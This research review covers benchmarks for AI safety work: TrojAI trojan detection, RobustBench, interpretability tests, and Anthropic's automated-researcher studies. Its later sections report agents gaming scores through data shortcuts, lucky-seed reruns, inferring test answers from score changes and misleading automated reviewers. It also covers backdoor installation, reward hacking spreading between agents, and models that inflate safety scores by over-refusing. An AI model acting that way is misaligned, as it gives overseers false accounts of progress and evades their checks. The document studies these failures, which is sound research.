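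For each round, NIST trained a batch of models, about half of them with trojans, and usually divided the batch into three sets. It published the training set, which teams used to build detectors. Teams could submit a detector roughly every 12 hours. NIST ran it on the secret test set, on machines cut off from the internet, and posted the score. The third set, the holdout, showed whether a team had fitted its detector to the test set. Over the programme, NIST made 19,264 models for tasks ranging from classifying images to spotting malware and answering questions.

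NIST did not send the test models to the teams, though that would have been much simpler. Reese and colleagues explain that people might then have inspected the models by hand, and IARPA wanted automatic detectors. The precautions seem to have worked. When the evaluators examined several teams' entries in an image round from February 2021, detectors often did better on the training models than on the test models, but not noticeably better on the test models than on the holdout.

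A common score still compares only what the organiser includes. RobustBench ranks models trained to be robust, and *VanillaBench* (2026) adds the ordinary models it leaves out. The newest robust models have come closer to the accuracy of ordinary models on unaltered images, but a substantial gap remains, especially on CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with 100 classes. Readers can't see this gap from the robustness ranking alone.

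### Catching weak methods

A defence against adversarial examples can score well without being robust. Many attacks follow the model's gradient, which indicates how a small change to each pixel would affect the model's error. If a defence flattens the gradient, these attacks have no direction to follow, and the defence gets a high score even though a different attack would break it. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on true robust accuracy.

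When Croce and colleagues wrote, the field had produced more than 3,000 papers, and it was often unclear which defences helped. For almost all the models, AutoAttack gave lower robust accuracy than the original publications had reported. The leaderboard's organisers also refused three types of entry that tend to defeat standard attacks without adding much robustness: models with zero gradients, models that behave randomly, and models that solve an optimisation problem each time they classify an image. They accepted that this could bias the leaderboard, and promised to relax the rules if somebody found a reliable standard test for such models.

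Defenders might also learn to beat AutoAttack in particular. The organisers therefore invited outsiders to design attacks against individual entries, and published the lowest accuracy any attack had produced for each entry. An earlier project, RobustML, had relied on outside attacks alone, which arrived too infrequently to keep its picture of the field up to date.

Alignment training methods have the same weakness. An evaluator checking whether training removed a flaw from a language model can count only the failures the test provokes, so a weak test makes every method look better than it is. A suite for such methods would need a strong standard attack and some reward for outsiders who break a leading entry.

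In interpretability, shared tests quickly raised doubts about sparse autoencoders, which had attracted high hopes. *AxBench* (2025) tests whether a tool can steer a model towards a chosen concept, and reports that even simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders.

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion on a different task. One of its tests is whether a tool can isolate quantities that researchers already know help cause a model's answer. Its results cast doubt on sparse autoencoders for this purpose but support attribution methods, which estimate how much each internal component contributes to an output. A year later, AuditBench's results with sparse autoencoders were also disappointing.

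A sparse autoencoder that steers a model badly could still do well on some other tests. *SAEBench* (2025) scores sparse autoencoders on several measures. Sparse probing checks whether a handful of features is enough to recognise a concept. The unlearning test checks whether researchers can use the features to make a model forget something. Another measure looks for feature absorption, a fault in which the feature for a general concept fails to activate in some cases because a more specific feature activates instead.

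More than a year after AxBench, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) published a partial rebuttal, *Steering LLMs?*. They chose and labelled the features with a supervised procedure, which learns from examples with known answers. Sparse autoencoders then came close to AxBench's reference method, LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a small set of added weights. The original result therefore partly reflected how researchers had picked the features. TrojAI's evaluators similarly found that sparse autoencoders showed potential but had trouble isolating trojans without more supervision. The shared benchmark helped to clarify what the disagreement was about, because both sides could report results on the same scale.

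Simple methods did well in trojan detection too. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) tests a linear classifier on several TrojAI rounds. The classifier takes a model's weights as input, in one long list of numbers, and is trained to separate clean models from trojaned ones. The score is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that a detector rates a random trojaned model as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

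Reese and colleagues report an AUC of 0.99 for a linear classifier of this kind on an image recognition round, against 0.96 for its best rival. On a later object detection round it scored only 0.52, while the best rival reached 0.93. The first result alone could have suggested that the problem was nearly solved. That high score was also partly due to how NIST made its models. Many began as copies of a public model, so a detector could subtract the original weights and examine what had changed. Losing that shortcut doesn't explain the later failure, because NIST started from public models in object detection as well.

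The contest in removing trojans exposed weak methods even more plainly. NIST used a score called fidelity:

fidelity = (trigger success before − trigger success after) / trigger success before × (ability after / ability before)

The first factor is the share of the trojan's effect that a method removes, and the second is the share of the model's ordinary ability that survives. For clean models, only the second factor counts. By late December 2024, the language model leaderboard had seven entries. The best scored 0.52, and the trigger still worked about 66% of the time. NIST's example program, supplied to show teams how to package a submission, came third with 0.45. In the bottom two entries, the repaired models answered about a quarter of the questions correctly on MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice exam, which is about what guessing would achieve. These entries had weakened the trojan by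 destroying the model's ordinary ability, and a score based on trigger success alone would have ranked both above the winner.

### The cost of joining

RobustBench's software library gives access to more than 80 robust models, and a newcomer can score a model with a few lines of code. Small, free test sets have attracted many researchers before. An essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems cites a count of more than 15,000 papers that report results on CIFAR-10.

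TrojAI was less successful at attracting participants. NIST published its training models and opened the leaderboard to teams that IARPA did not fund. Reese and colleagues write that researchers around the world used the models, but that the programme engaged the wider community less than they had hoped. They don't say why, but one likely reason is the work a submission took. Each detector had to run unattended on NIST's machines, while research code is often written to run with its author watching. A team whose program crashed had to upload a new version and wait for the logs. Donoho counts this kind of discipline among the requirements of the common task framework for everyone who works within it.

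Shared scoring is more expensive with large models. Training one of TrojAI's simpler image classifiers took five to ten hours on a high-end graphics processor. NIST released 1,000 training models for the image round of June 2020, but only 12 for its first language model round, in April 2024. It had shrunk the training sets partly to encourage detectors that need few examples. But the April test set also had only 12 models, and four teams got a perfect AUC on it, so the score could not rank them. An alignment suite for language models would face this expense from the start.

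### Whether effort went to what works

TrojAI teams certainly responded to the score. At first the main measure was cross-entropy, which compares a detector's stated probability p that a model has a trojan with the truth y, where y is 1 for a trojaned model and 0 for a clean one:

cross-entropy = −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

Lower scores are better, and a detector that always answers 50% scores 0.69. Confident mistakes are penalized heavily. If a model is clean, a detector that gives it a 99.9% chance of having a trojan scores 6.9, while one that gives it 90% scores 2.3. Teams learned to cap their probabilities and spent a lot of time adjusting them, which improved their scores without finding any more trojans. NIST eventually made AUC the main measure because it depends only on how well a detector ranks the models.

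It is hard to tell from the scores whether detection improved. The best cross-entropy was 0.30 in Round 1 and 0.25 in Round 10, and it fluctuated in between. NIST aimed to make the rounds harder and kept changing the task, so detection could have improved even if the scores stayed flat. Speech researchers could see their error rates fall because they often repeated the same kind of test.

One remedy is to run detectors from one round on the models from another. The evaluators tried this with three image rounds from August 2020 to February 2021. One team's best detectors for the December round did poorly on the other two. Another team's detectors did well on the February models but failed on the earlier ones. A third team, with researchers from Purdue and Rutgers, produced detectors that generalised more broadly with each round. The evaluators later tried to run old detectors on the image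 models of September 2022, but a software upgrade had made the two incompatible. An organiser who wants to measure progress over several years has to keep old test sets and entries working.

In image recognition, according to the essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, models that ranked high on CIFAR-10 largely ranked high on ImageNet, a much bigger collection of photographs, and the ImageNet ranking carried over to many other datasets. The accuracy figures did not carry over. TrojAI detectors, by contrast, often failed to transfer even between rounds of the same task, so a high rank was weaker evidence of a generally good method. Reese and colleagues conclude that teams put a lot of effort into tuning detectors for each round, which limited how far the early ones generalised.

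The detectors' sharpest setback came with language models. After the perfect scores of April 2024, every detector in the October round had an AUC below 0.6, close to guessing. The evaluators also tested the April round's leading detectors on 12 models whose trojan triggers worked less than 95% of the time. Some still did well, but the worst fell to roughly the level of guessing. In a similar check on an older question-answering round, most detectors' AUC had dropped by less than 0.05.

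Teams also seemed willing to explore. Once a team had beaten the target for a round, it tended to submit more experimental detectors, many of which did badly. The evaluators found that combining the best detector from each team beat the best single entry in 10 of the first 11 rounds. The combination had an advantage because it learned from labelled test models, but the result still suggests that lower-ranked teams had found clues the winner missed. This is some evidence against the worry that leaderboards narrow research.

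In adversarial robustness, a trustworthy leaderboard has recorded steady but small progress. The leading CIFAR-10 entry in March 2021 had a robust accuracy of 66.6%, compared with 65.9% for a model with the same architecture five months earlier. The gain was probably real, since an additional attack by the models' own developers lowered the two figures by no more than 0.02 percentage points. But Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write in *Position* that even this "toy" problem remains largely unsolved, and that many evaluations of defences still lack rigour.

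Not all interpretability researchers moved away from sparse autoencoders after the three benchmarks of early 2025. Jørgensen and Hansen, for example, took the tool's poor result on AxBench as a reason to improve it. That may be a good use of a leaderboard, but it means funders can't rely on a low score alone to decide where to send their money.

### How far the comparison holds for alignment

Alignment research already has some of the shared infrastructure that advocates of shared testbeds say it lacks. AuditBench offers shared models and a scorer, and at least one later group has used both. Alignment researchers have more trouble agreeing on what a test should count as success, and the history of robustness research suggests this could make methods hard to rank. RobustBench could rank defences because everyone accepted a precise definition of an attack: a small change to an image that makes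 the model give the wrong class.

Rando and colleagues argue that the field lost this advantage when it turned to language models. "Harmful" output has no formal definition, and an attacker may write any prompt or even retrain the model. Automated search works poorly on text, so at the time of their paper human experts still found the strongest attacks, and there was no good equivalent of AutoAttack. Researchers often use another language model to judge the output, but a defence that filters replies much as the judge does can get a nearly perfect score while missing everything the judge misses. Rando and colleagues fear that another decade of such work may produce no meaningful progress.

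Planted behaviours avoid part of this problem, because the organiser decides in advance what counts as the flaw. But in TrojAI, models that nobody had tampered with sometimes developed weaknesses of their own, such as associating cows with grass. Detectors flagged some of these models, and TrojAI scored the flags as false alarms, although a buyer might well have wanted to know about the weaknesses.

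The way NIST planted a trojan also affected how easy it was to find. The evaluators trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to detect an active trojan from a language model's internal activity. The probes had an average AUC of 0.998 when the model had learned to produce the malicious text immediately after the trigger, but 0.865 when the text could come anywhere after it. AuditBench's ranking similarly depended on the planting method, so the method probably affects results in tests with planted answers generally.

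### The missing control group

None of these fields can be compared with a similar field that did without shared scoring. TrojAI ran from 2020, while academic research on trojans was growing quickly anyway, so nobody can say which detectors would have appeared without it. Its hardest rounds came as language models were growing fast, so the weak results at the end may reflect a harder problem more than a failing of the programme. The essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems calls the success of benchmarks "more of a hindsight observation than a scientific lesson".

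The same difficulty affects Donoho's claim that machine learning succeeded where researchers applied the common task framework. Robustness and trojan detection give further reason for caution, because neither field has solved its main problem despite having public data and standard scoring and, in TrojAI's case, secret tests and a government referee. At most, then, the framework helps a field whose problem is already tractable.

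There is better evidence that shared tests expose weak methods than that leaderboards direct effort to the right place. AutoAttack re-scored defences that their inventors had already tested, so only the test changed. Almost every score dropped, which is hard to explain unless the original tests were weak. Nobody has tested the claim about leaderboards as cleanly. That would take two similar groups of researchers, one with a leaderboard and one without, and a later test that neither had seen.

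## How far do automated researchers get when given a score to raise?

AI agents make an experiment like that much easier, because an organiser can run the same team twice under different rules. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) described an agent that fine-tunes models with little human help to reduce failures such as sycophancy and political bias. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, then published two larger studies that year in which teams of agents worked to raise an alignment score. In the first, published in April, nine agents working on weak-to-strong supervision far outscored two human researchers. In the second, published in August, teams of five agents took on ten alignment failures and improved the score on every one.

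### Nine agents and a weak teacher

For the April study, Wen and colleagues chose two open models from the Qwen family, a teacher with half a billion parameters and a student with four billion. The teacher labelled one reply in each pair of chat replies as better, making many mistakes, and the student had to learn from those labels. With models this small, each training run took less than two hours.

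Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four published methods: training on all the teacher's labels, training only on its confident labels, drawing out the student's own judgements without labels, and training the student to write critiques that help the teacher. The best reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23. EleutherAI, an open-source AI research group, had also found the problem hard, getting generally negative results from several changes to weak-to-strong training.

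Wen and colleagues then ran nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents. Each had an isolated workspace, the researchers' code for the published methods, a forum for sharing findings, a store for sharing code, and a remote scorer. Each agent was given a different, deliberately vague starting direction, such as reweighting the training data, and then chose its own experiments. The agents had done worse in early trials, when the researchers prescribed a fixed sequence of planning, coding and testing. Without that sequence, they often ran a check that took little compute before starting a full training run.

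Within five days, the agents reached a PGR of 0.97, almost matching a student trained on correct labels. They worked for 800 agent-hours in total, which cost about $18,000.

The gap between 0.97 and 0.23 exaggerates the agents' advantage over people. At eight hours a day, two researchers would have put in about 112 hours, a seventh of the agents' time. They were also tuning old methods, while the agents could invent new ones and started from the researchers' code. The agents could use the scorer as often as they liked, so they were partly fitting their methods to the test set. The researchers also disqualified some entries for cheating. Results on new tasks are therefore better evidence than the 0.97.

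### How one of the methods works

The best method that Wen and colleagues describe in detail scored 0.93. It relies on the fact that the better of two replies should still be better when the two swap places.

1. Show the student each pair of replies in both orders and record its internal activity. Train a small classifier on that activity, without any labels, to find a pattern that gives a confident verdict and reverses when the replies swap places.
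2. This classifier sorts the replies into two groups but can't tell which group is better. Choose the interpretation that agrees with the teacher on most pairs.
3. Build a new training set in which pairs appear often if the classifier and the teacher confidently agree about them, and rarely if they disagree.
4. Fine-tune the student on this set, using the teacher's labels.
5. Try small random changes to the student's weights, and move the weights in the direction that makes its verdicts more confident and more consistent between the two orders.
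6. Do all of this 16 times with different random starting points, discard the outlying predictions and average the rest.

For step 5, the agents' method gives each pair a score:

score = (1 − |p₁ − (1 − p₂)|) × |2p₁ − 1|

Here p₁ is the probability the student gives to the first reply being better, and p₂ is the probability it gives to whichever reply is in first position being better after the two swap places. A student that gives 0.9 and then 0.1 prefers the same reply both times and scores 0.8. A student that gives 0.9 both times favours whichever reply comes first and scores only 0.16.

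The method never uses a correct label and makes limited use of the teacher, whose labels mainly point the student in the right direction. Much of the improvement probably comes from judgements that the student could already make but didn't express reliably. That would be useful with a future model that knows more than its supervisors, but the method offers little help if the model doesn't already have the right answer in some form.

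### From small models to Claude Sonnet 4

Wen and colleagues next tried two of the agents' methods on judging whether mathematical solutions and computer programs are correct, tasks the agents had not used in their search. The researchers could adjust a method's settings but not its components. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the top method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, the latter still about twice the human-tuned result. The other method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on coding. It relied heavily on the student's untrained judgements, which were much weaker for code.

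All of these tests used the same two small models. To test the ideas on a commercial model, the researchers applied EM Posterior, a method that had scored 0.78 in the original contest, to Claude Sonnet 4 using Anthropic's production training system. EM Posterior first prompts the untrained strong model to choose between two replies, using several wordings and both orders, and measures how strongly it favors one. From this it estimates which of the teacher's labels are likely to be wrong and corrects them. It then trains the student on the corrected labels and uses the student's new predictions to correct them again.

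On Claude Sonnet 4, the best version improved the result by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Wen and colleagues explain that the untrained model leaned too weakly towards either reply for its preferences to correct many labels. They had only asked it for an immediate "A" or "B", and suspect that it would have given a clearer signal if it had reasoned first. More generally, they acknowledge that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data used to develop them.

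EM Posterior, the method tried on Sonnet 4, ranked well below the agents' best, and no result has been published for the top method on a production model. Yet Anthropic's summary describes the method tried on Sonnet 4 as the agents' most effective, and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reported that the winning method had failed in production. One failed attempt with a weaker method doesn't show that the best one would fail too, but it does mean that the April study offers no evidence of success beyond small models.

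### Ten alignment failures

In August, Chen and colleagues tested a wider range of problems. For each of ten failures, they chose a small open model with plenty of room for improvement and gave five Claude Opus 4.8 agents up to 48 hours to fix the failure. They have since dropped the word "reliably" from the study's title, which is now *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*.

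Four other agents first surveyed the published research. Each of the five then read the survey and the leaderboard, chose a method, and wrote a short paper describing it before seeing any results. If an automated monitor approved the code, the agent trained the model on one graphics processor for about 30 minutes and sent it to a separate evaluator. The rules banned training on benchmark data or on answers from a stronger model. The agents knew which three to five benchmarks counted towards the score but never saw the test questions. The researchers kept another benchmark hidden to check whether the improvements carried over to it.

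The scores below come from Chen and colleagues. Each is the share of the gap to a perfect result that the best method closed, combined across benchmarks. The human ideas came from 28 researchers, who covered seven of the ten failures.

| Alignment failure | Agents' best method | Best human idea |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward hacking | 96% | 0% |
| Deception | 82% | 51% |
| Prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in data) | 79% | 2% |
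| Jailbreaks | 67% | 10% |
| Social bias | 60% | 0% |
| Privacy violation | 57% | – |
| Power seeking | 41% | 0% |
| Hallucination | 40% | – |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% | – |
| Sycophancy | 26% | 12% |

A combined score can hide large differences between tests. The winning sycophancy method closed 68% of the gap on a test of how models give feedback and 33% on a test based on personal disputes. Its combined score was 26%, which implies that it closed only about 8% on the third test.

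Chen and colleagues also repeated the sycophancy contest without the forum and leaderboard, so that the agents could not learn from one another. The history of leaderboards lacks a comparison of this kind. After 150 methods, the best score was 17%, compared with 23% when the agents could share. This is weak evidence that sharing results helps, because each condition in this comparison had only one run, and scores varied by more than this difference when the researchers repeated a condition.

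### What carried over to other tests

On all ten failures, the top-ranked method also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. Some hidden tests were more demanding than others. The one for deception was an entirely separate benchmark, but the one for power seeking used new games from the same collection that the agents had been optimising for.

Petri, the automated auditor, provided a more independent check because the researchers had not used it to choose the agents' methods. Its results are therefore less likely to reflect lucky selection. Claude Sonnet 4.6 invented new scenarios, held conversations of one, three or five turns with the model, and graded the model's worst behaviour from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most harmful. The agents' methods made the models safer for almost every failure and conversation length. The methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, although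 the largest had only 14 billion parameters.

A higher place on the leaderboard didn't always mean a safer model in the audit. Chen and colleagues audited four methods from different parts of the ranking for each of two failures:

| | Untrained model | Near the bottom | Middle | Winner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deception | 7.5 | 8.1 | 5.4 | 5.7 |
| Prompt injection | 8.7 | 7.8 | 2.5 | 2.1 |

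Almost all of the improvement came from moving up to the middle of the ranking. For deception, a method near the bottom had a positive leaderboard score but made the model worse in the audit. Chen and colleagues don't claim that the benefit always levels off like this, because they checked so few methods.

The results depended much more on how many benchmarks the agents had to improve. A prompt-injection team given just one benchmark closed 71% of the gap on it. Of the other two benchmarks, its method closed 2% of the gap on one and made the model slightly worse on the other (−12%). The researchers repeated the experiment on jailbreaks with three teams of eight agents, giving each team a different benchmark. Every team improved its own score, but on tests the team had not seen, its winning method changed the model's results by an average of less than 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1.

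### Agents against 28 researchers

The human researchers had worked on technical AI safety for an average of 2.5 years, and each had published on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours to write a proposal, and submitted 30 in total. Chen and colleagues then trained models according to the proposals and scored them. The agents found a better method than the best human one on all seven failures, taking 6.4 hours on average.

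This comparison is more between a search and a single guess than between agents and people. The researchers could not test their idea and revise it, while each team of agents tried roughly 150 methods and could adjust each one after seeing earlier scores. Even if all 150 methods had been equally good, the highest score would have been above average by chance. The 6.4 hours is also the time for five agents working at once, or about 32 agent-hours. Chen and colleagues say they don't treat this as a direct comparison.

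Anthropic's announcement reports a wider difference for deception, with the agents closing 85% of the gap and the humans 20%. The 20% appears to be the average for all the human ideas. The best human idea that preserved the model's general abilities closed 51%, and another closed 68% but damaged those abilities too much to count. An agent could have learned of that damage and tried again, but the researcher had no second attempt.

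The best human and agent ideas were sometimes similar. For deception, the leading human proposal and the leading agent method both involved asking the model a plain question, recording its honest answer, and training it to give the same answer under pressure. The agents' version added pairs of examples that differed only in whether they contained a true or a false statement. This taught the model to correct falsehoods without contradicting everything a user said.

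Chen and colleagues also gave 30 teams of agents a human idea as a starting point and let another 30 choose their own. The two groups did about equally well. This suggests that agents don't need a human idea when they have a good score to guide them. It doesn't show that agents choose problems as well as researchers do, because people had already chosen the failures and the benchmarks.

The agents were much cheaper than the human researchers, even if the contest between them was unequal. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, not counting the computing used for training, while the researchers earned $150 an hour.

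### What the capability check let through

To stop agents from making models safer but less useful, Chen and colleagues tested three general abilities: knowledge, mathematics and following instructions. They rejected a method only if the 95% confidence interval for the trained model's score lay entirely below the untrained model's.

That rule is lenient when the tests are small. Suppose a model follows the instructions correctly in 70% of 200 prompts before training, with a confidence interval of about six points in each direction. The interval after training is about as wide, so the two stop overlapping only if the score falls by around 13 points. An ordinary statistical test of the difference would detect a fall of nine or ten.

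All ten winning models passed, but all ten also became worse at following instructions, which is unlikely to be chance. If training had no effect and each score were independently as likely to rise as to fall, all ten would fall about once in a thousand tries. Knowledge scores held steady or improved in eight of the ten models and mathematics scores in seven, although the reward-hacking winner lost 10 points in mathematics. Anthropic's announcement said the fixes worked "without degrading capabilities", while the revised paper says more accurately that they "largely" preserved them.

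A method can also look safe on the three tests by making the model refuse more requests, so Chen and colleagues measured refusals of harmless requests in some of their additional experiments. In the single-benchmark jailbreak contests, the methods that failed this check had much higher safety scores than the ones that passed. One of the rejected models answered only 6% of harmless requests.

The same thing happened with larger models. Twelve agents spent a week improving a 32-billion-parameter model on ten kinds of safety behaviour at once, with Petri scoring the results. The best acceptable method scored 21.6 out of 100. Another scored 48.0, but its model refused too many harmless requests. The researchers rejected 73 methods, 69 of them for that reason. With a 72-billion-parameter model, the best acceptable score was 38.7, and excessive refusal contributed to 84 of 90 rejections. Without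 the extra check, the leaderboard would have rewarded models that had become less helpful.

### Training an early Claude Opus 4.8

The most realistic test used an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had received some alignment training, but not most of what Anthropic gave the released model. Chen and colleagues asked a slightly less capable model, Claude Sonnet 5, to reduce all ten failures together. To keep the experiments quick, they let Sonnet 5 create training data but not invent new training methods.

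In about 60 hours, the agent tried more than 50 solutions. The best one closed 65% of the gap to a perfect Petri score, compared with 72% for the released Claude Opus 4.8. That solution used about 2,400 training examples, made from simple templates and public datasets. Published training pipelines for open models have used hundreds of thousands of human or automated preference judgements, and sometimes more than a million.

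This is much stronger evidence of practical value than the April attempt on Sonnet 4. It also shows that an agent can improve a model more capable than itself. But the agent was trying to raise the Petri score, so Petri was no longer an independent test. The agent may have found training data that worked especially well against Petri's style of questioning. Anthropic's full alignment training also had to prepare the released model for many situations outside these ten failures. A fairer comparison would test both models with a new audit that neither the agent nor the researchers had used during development.

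### Is evaluation the new bottleneck?

Wen and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck in alignment research is moving from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations. Anthropic's summary says only that this could happen. The reasoning is that agents can try so many ideas so cheaply that they don't need a researcher's instinct for the promising ones, but they do need a score that goes up only when a method has really improved.

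If this is right, it is the strongest recent argument for shared test suites. Many groups could pay for agents to search for methods, but few can build a test suite that remains valid under that search. A good suite would be useful to all these groups, and its builders would lose little by sharing it.

The August results support this argument, because the choice of tests determined whether the agents found something useful or misleading. Agents with one prompt-injection benchmark found a method that didn't work on the others, whereas agents with three found a method that also reduced the failure in fresh audits. In the larger models, the refusal check determined whether the winner was a helpful assistant or one that refused to help people.

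Cotton-Barratt (2026) similarly argues in *Three types of automated alignment work* that designing measures is often the hardest part of empirical alignment research, and that it is harder to automate than running experiments because it has no clear signal of progress. Agents will learn to run alignment experiments anyway as companies automate the rest of AI research, so people who want to prepare for that should work on specifying better targets.

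But neither Anthropic study measured what slows alignment research down. Both began with problems that already had a score, and Anthropic acknowledges that weak-to-strong supervision was unusually well suited to automation. We can't conclude that ideas are also plentiful for problems nobody knows how to score, such as working out what a future system should aim for.

Experiments may also become a bottleneck again, even with a perfect test. Chen and colleagues could test hundreds of ideas because each took about 30 minutes of training. They point out that more serious failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, and may need many long trials to observe reliably.

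Even with better tests, people still have to decide what the scores mean together. Bowkis and colleagues warn that several pieces of evidence can share the same mistake, so a safety assessment that treats them as independent will be overconfident. The August study has this weakness because Claude models proposed the methods, approved the code, and conducted and graded the audits. If they share a blind spot, a method could pass every stage without fixing the problem it targets. A shared suite could reduce this risk by using judges from several developers and some tests that don't need an AI judge.

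The bottleneck argument also supports shared tests more than it supports public competition. In both studies, the agents competed and cooperated inside one company's experiment. Other groups could use the same tests and get much of the benefit without publishing a ranking.

No one appears to have independently replicated either study as of early December 2026, and two of the three researchers on the August study had also worked on the April one. Both teams have released their code. The main April run cost $18,000, so many universities and nonprofits could afford to repeat it. They would learn the most by using agents from another company and testing the winning methods on models and tasks chosen after the search had finished.

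## How do automated researchers game a score, and what limits it?

The agents in both Anthropic studies sometimes raised the score without improving the method it was supposed to measure. Wen and colleagues describe four ways this happened in the April study on weak-to-strong supervision. They had not predicted any of the four, even though they had put considerable effort into making the tasks hard to game.

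Agents found shortcuts in the data. The mathematics task was to judge whether solutions were correct, and an agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem is often the right one. It could then judge solutions by counting answers, without checking any reasoning or learning anything from the weak teacher. For the coding task, the researchers had mixed programs from several language models so that one model's style wouldn't reveal which programs were correct. An agent sorted the programs by which model had probably written them and worked out which groups contained more correct ones.

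Agents also picked lucky random seeds. A seed fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the order of the examples, so the same method produces slightly better or worse models with different seeds. In an extreme case, an agent tried many seeds, used the best-scoring model to train the next generation, and repeated the process.

Agents never saw the correct answers, but they inferred some of them from changes in the score. An agent would change its prediction on one test example, leave the others alone and submit again. If the PGR went up, the new answer was right. The agents did this for the five examples they were least sure about. In a hypothetical test set of 1,000 examples, with the weak teacher and the strong ceiling 20 points apart, one corrected answer raises accuracy by 0.1 points and PGR by 0.005, which is visible if the scorer reports three decimal places. With unlimited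 submissions, an agent could work out every answer in the test set this way.

Finally, agents solved the coding task in a way it was meant to exclude. They wrote tests for the programs, ran them, and used the results as labels. This defeated the purpose of weak-to-strong supervision because it involved neither the weak teacher nor the strong student, though in most jobs it would be a sensible way to check whether a program works.

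Whether a trick counts as gaming therefore depends on what the task is for, and the organiser has to write that down. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) describes what can happen otherwise. In a pilot study, an agent tried to improve published results on 12 scientific tasks, using the original papers, code and data, and it severely gamed five of them. In some cases it tested its model on a favourable part of the test set and reported that as the main result. The paper notes that this needn't be malicious, since the official code often doesn't clearly define the metric or fix how the data is split.

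Wen and colleagues patched their tasks during the study, but the agents found new ways around the patches. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was about 10 across hundreds of hours of work. At any practical limit, the agents budgeted their submissions more carefully and the same tricks reappeared. A limit of 10 would also have left the agents with almost no feedback for honest research.

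### The August figures

The August study prevented some of these exploits. Agents submitted trained models instead of predictions and never saw the test questions, so they couldn't change one answer at a time or work out the answers separately. After each run, a monitor read the full record of every agent's work, including its written reasoning, and rated each part for suspicion from 1 to 5. It flagged a method if any part was rated 4 or higher, and Claude Opus 4.8 then reviewed the whole record.

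Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In 26 of the 39, the agent had re-run the same method in the hope of a luckier score, which one agent described as "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten, the agent had made training data that imitated the format of a benchmark. A few agents also tried to mislead the automated reviewer that had to approve their plans. Re-runs were the only kind of cheating that helped, and one of them, a lucky repeat of a method that already worked, reached the top three on its leaderboard. None of the 39 became the winner that the researchers reported.

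The true rate may be higher, because a monitor counts only what it detects. Chen and colleagues say that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that an agent more intent on the score might tamper with the scoring itself. We also can't tell whether the August safeguards reduced cheating, because Wen and colleagues list the kinds of gaming they saw in April but not how often it occurred.

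### Three runs at Arcadia Impact

Arcadia Impact, an AI safety organisation, described three runs of its own in August 2026. In each, four to six Claude agents worked on one task for up to about 16 hours, submitted a couple of hundred entries and saw their scores on a shared leaderboard. The researchers also held "check-ins", in which they copied an agent's conversation partway through a run and asked the copy what its goal was and whether it would behave differently without rivals or a leaderboard.

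The first task was to teach a model bundles of invented associations, such as red, dog and triangle, so that it could fill in the rest when given some of them. The best score rose steadily and the researcher in charge reported that the run had gone well, but the check-ins showed some gaming that the researcher had missed. One agent had dropped its own experiment to copy a competitor's. Another had stopped using the public score and was optimising against the held-out one. A third had decided that the differences between top scores were mostly noise and submitted more than ten near-identical entries in a row. Because the final ranking counted each agent's best result, every extra entry was another chance to win. At a check-in, an agent said it would have stopped doing this much earlier without the competition, and called it a "competition/leaderboard artifact".

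In the second run, the agents had to install a backdoor, or trojan, that would survive later training. They reached the maximum score almost at once, then built harder tests of their own and improved their methods against those. Eventually they found a way to install backdoors that random further training doesn't remove. A repeat with one fewer agent went much the same way. The researchers considered the second run by far their most successful, and think the agents were free to pursue the purpose of the task because they could no longer raise their score.

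That explanation is plausible, but the agents were still trying to raise a score, even though they had designed it themselves and got no reward for raising it. It may have helped that they needed the harder tests to learn something and had no reason to game them. The task may also have suited the agents, and one task repeated once isn't enough to distinguish these possibilities.

The third task was the most open-ended. The agents had to gather evidence for a blog post arguing that Claude's opinions about AI safety are spreading to the researchers who talk to it. Language models judged the drafts, and their scores were so noisy that the same text received 5.75 once and 3.0 another time. The agents soon noticed this and began resubmitting identical work, waiting for a generous score, so the post had barely changed after about 150 submissions. The researchers asked them to try something new,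 changed the scoring weights, and gave them a human-written draft, but each time the agents went back to resubmitting.

A second attempt with a different Claude model produced the same behaviour. One agent that restarted with no memory of the contest began collecting evidence from a research forum, but it returned to chasing the score when it lost first place. The researchers add that they had fixed the post's conclusion in advance, which may have suggested to the agents that misrepresentation was acceptable.

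### Cheating that spreads

Agents on a shared leaderboard often see each other's work, so a trick that one agent finds can spread to others. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested this with 17 experiments on 20,111 agents, having fixed the designs and predictions beforehand. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct program would fail. The instructions forbade writing code to fit particular tests and told the agent to stop and explain if it couldn't finish the task. An agent cheated if it made its program produce the wrong answer that the faulty test expected.

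Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams that shared a record of past submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, before the record contained anything to copy. Vaid traced the difference to a sentence about scoring in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of 68 lone agents that read this sentence, 30 cheated, compared with four of 68 team agents that saw an empty record without the sentence.

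When the record contained a cheat marked as accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting cheats only partly stopped later agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then read the record still cheated. In another, adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. One likely reason is that the next agent can still see a program that passes the test, even when it has been rejected.

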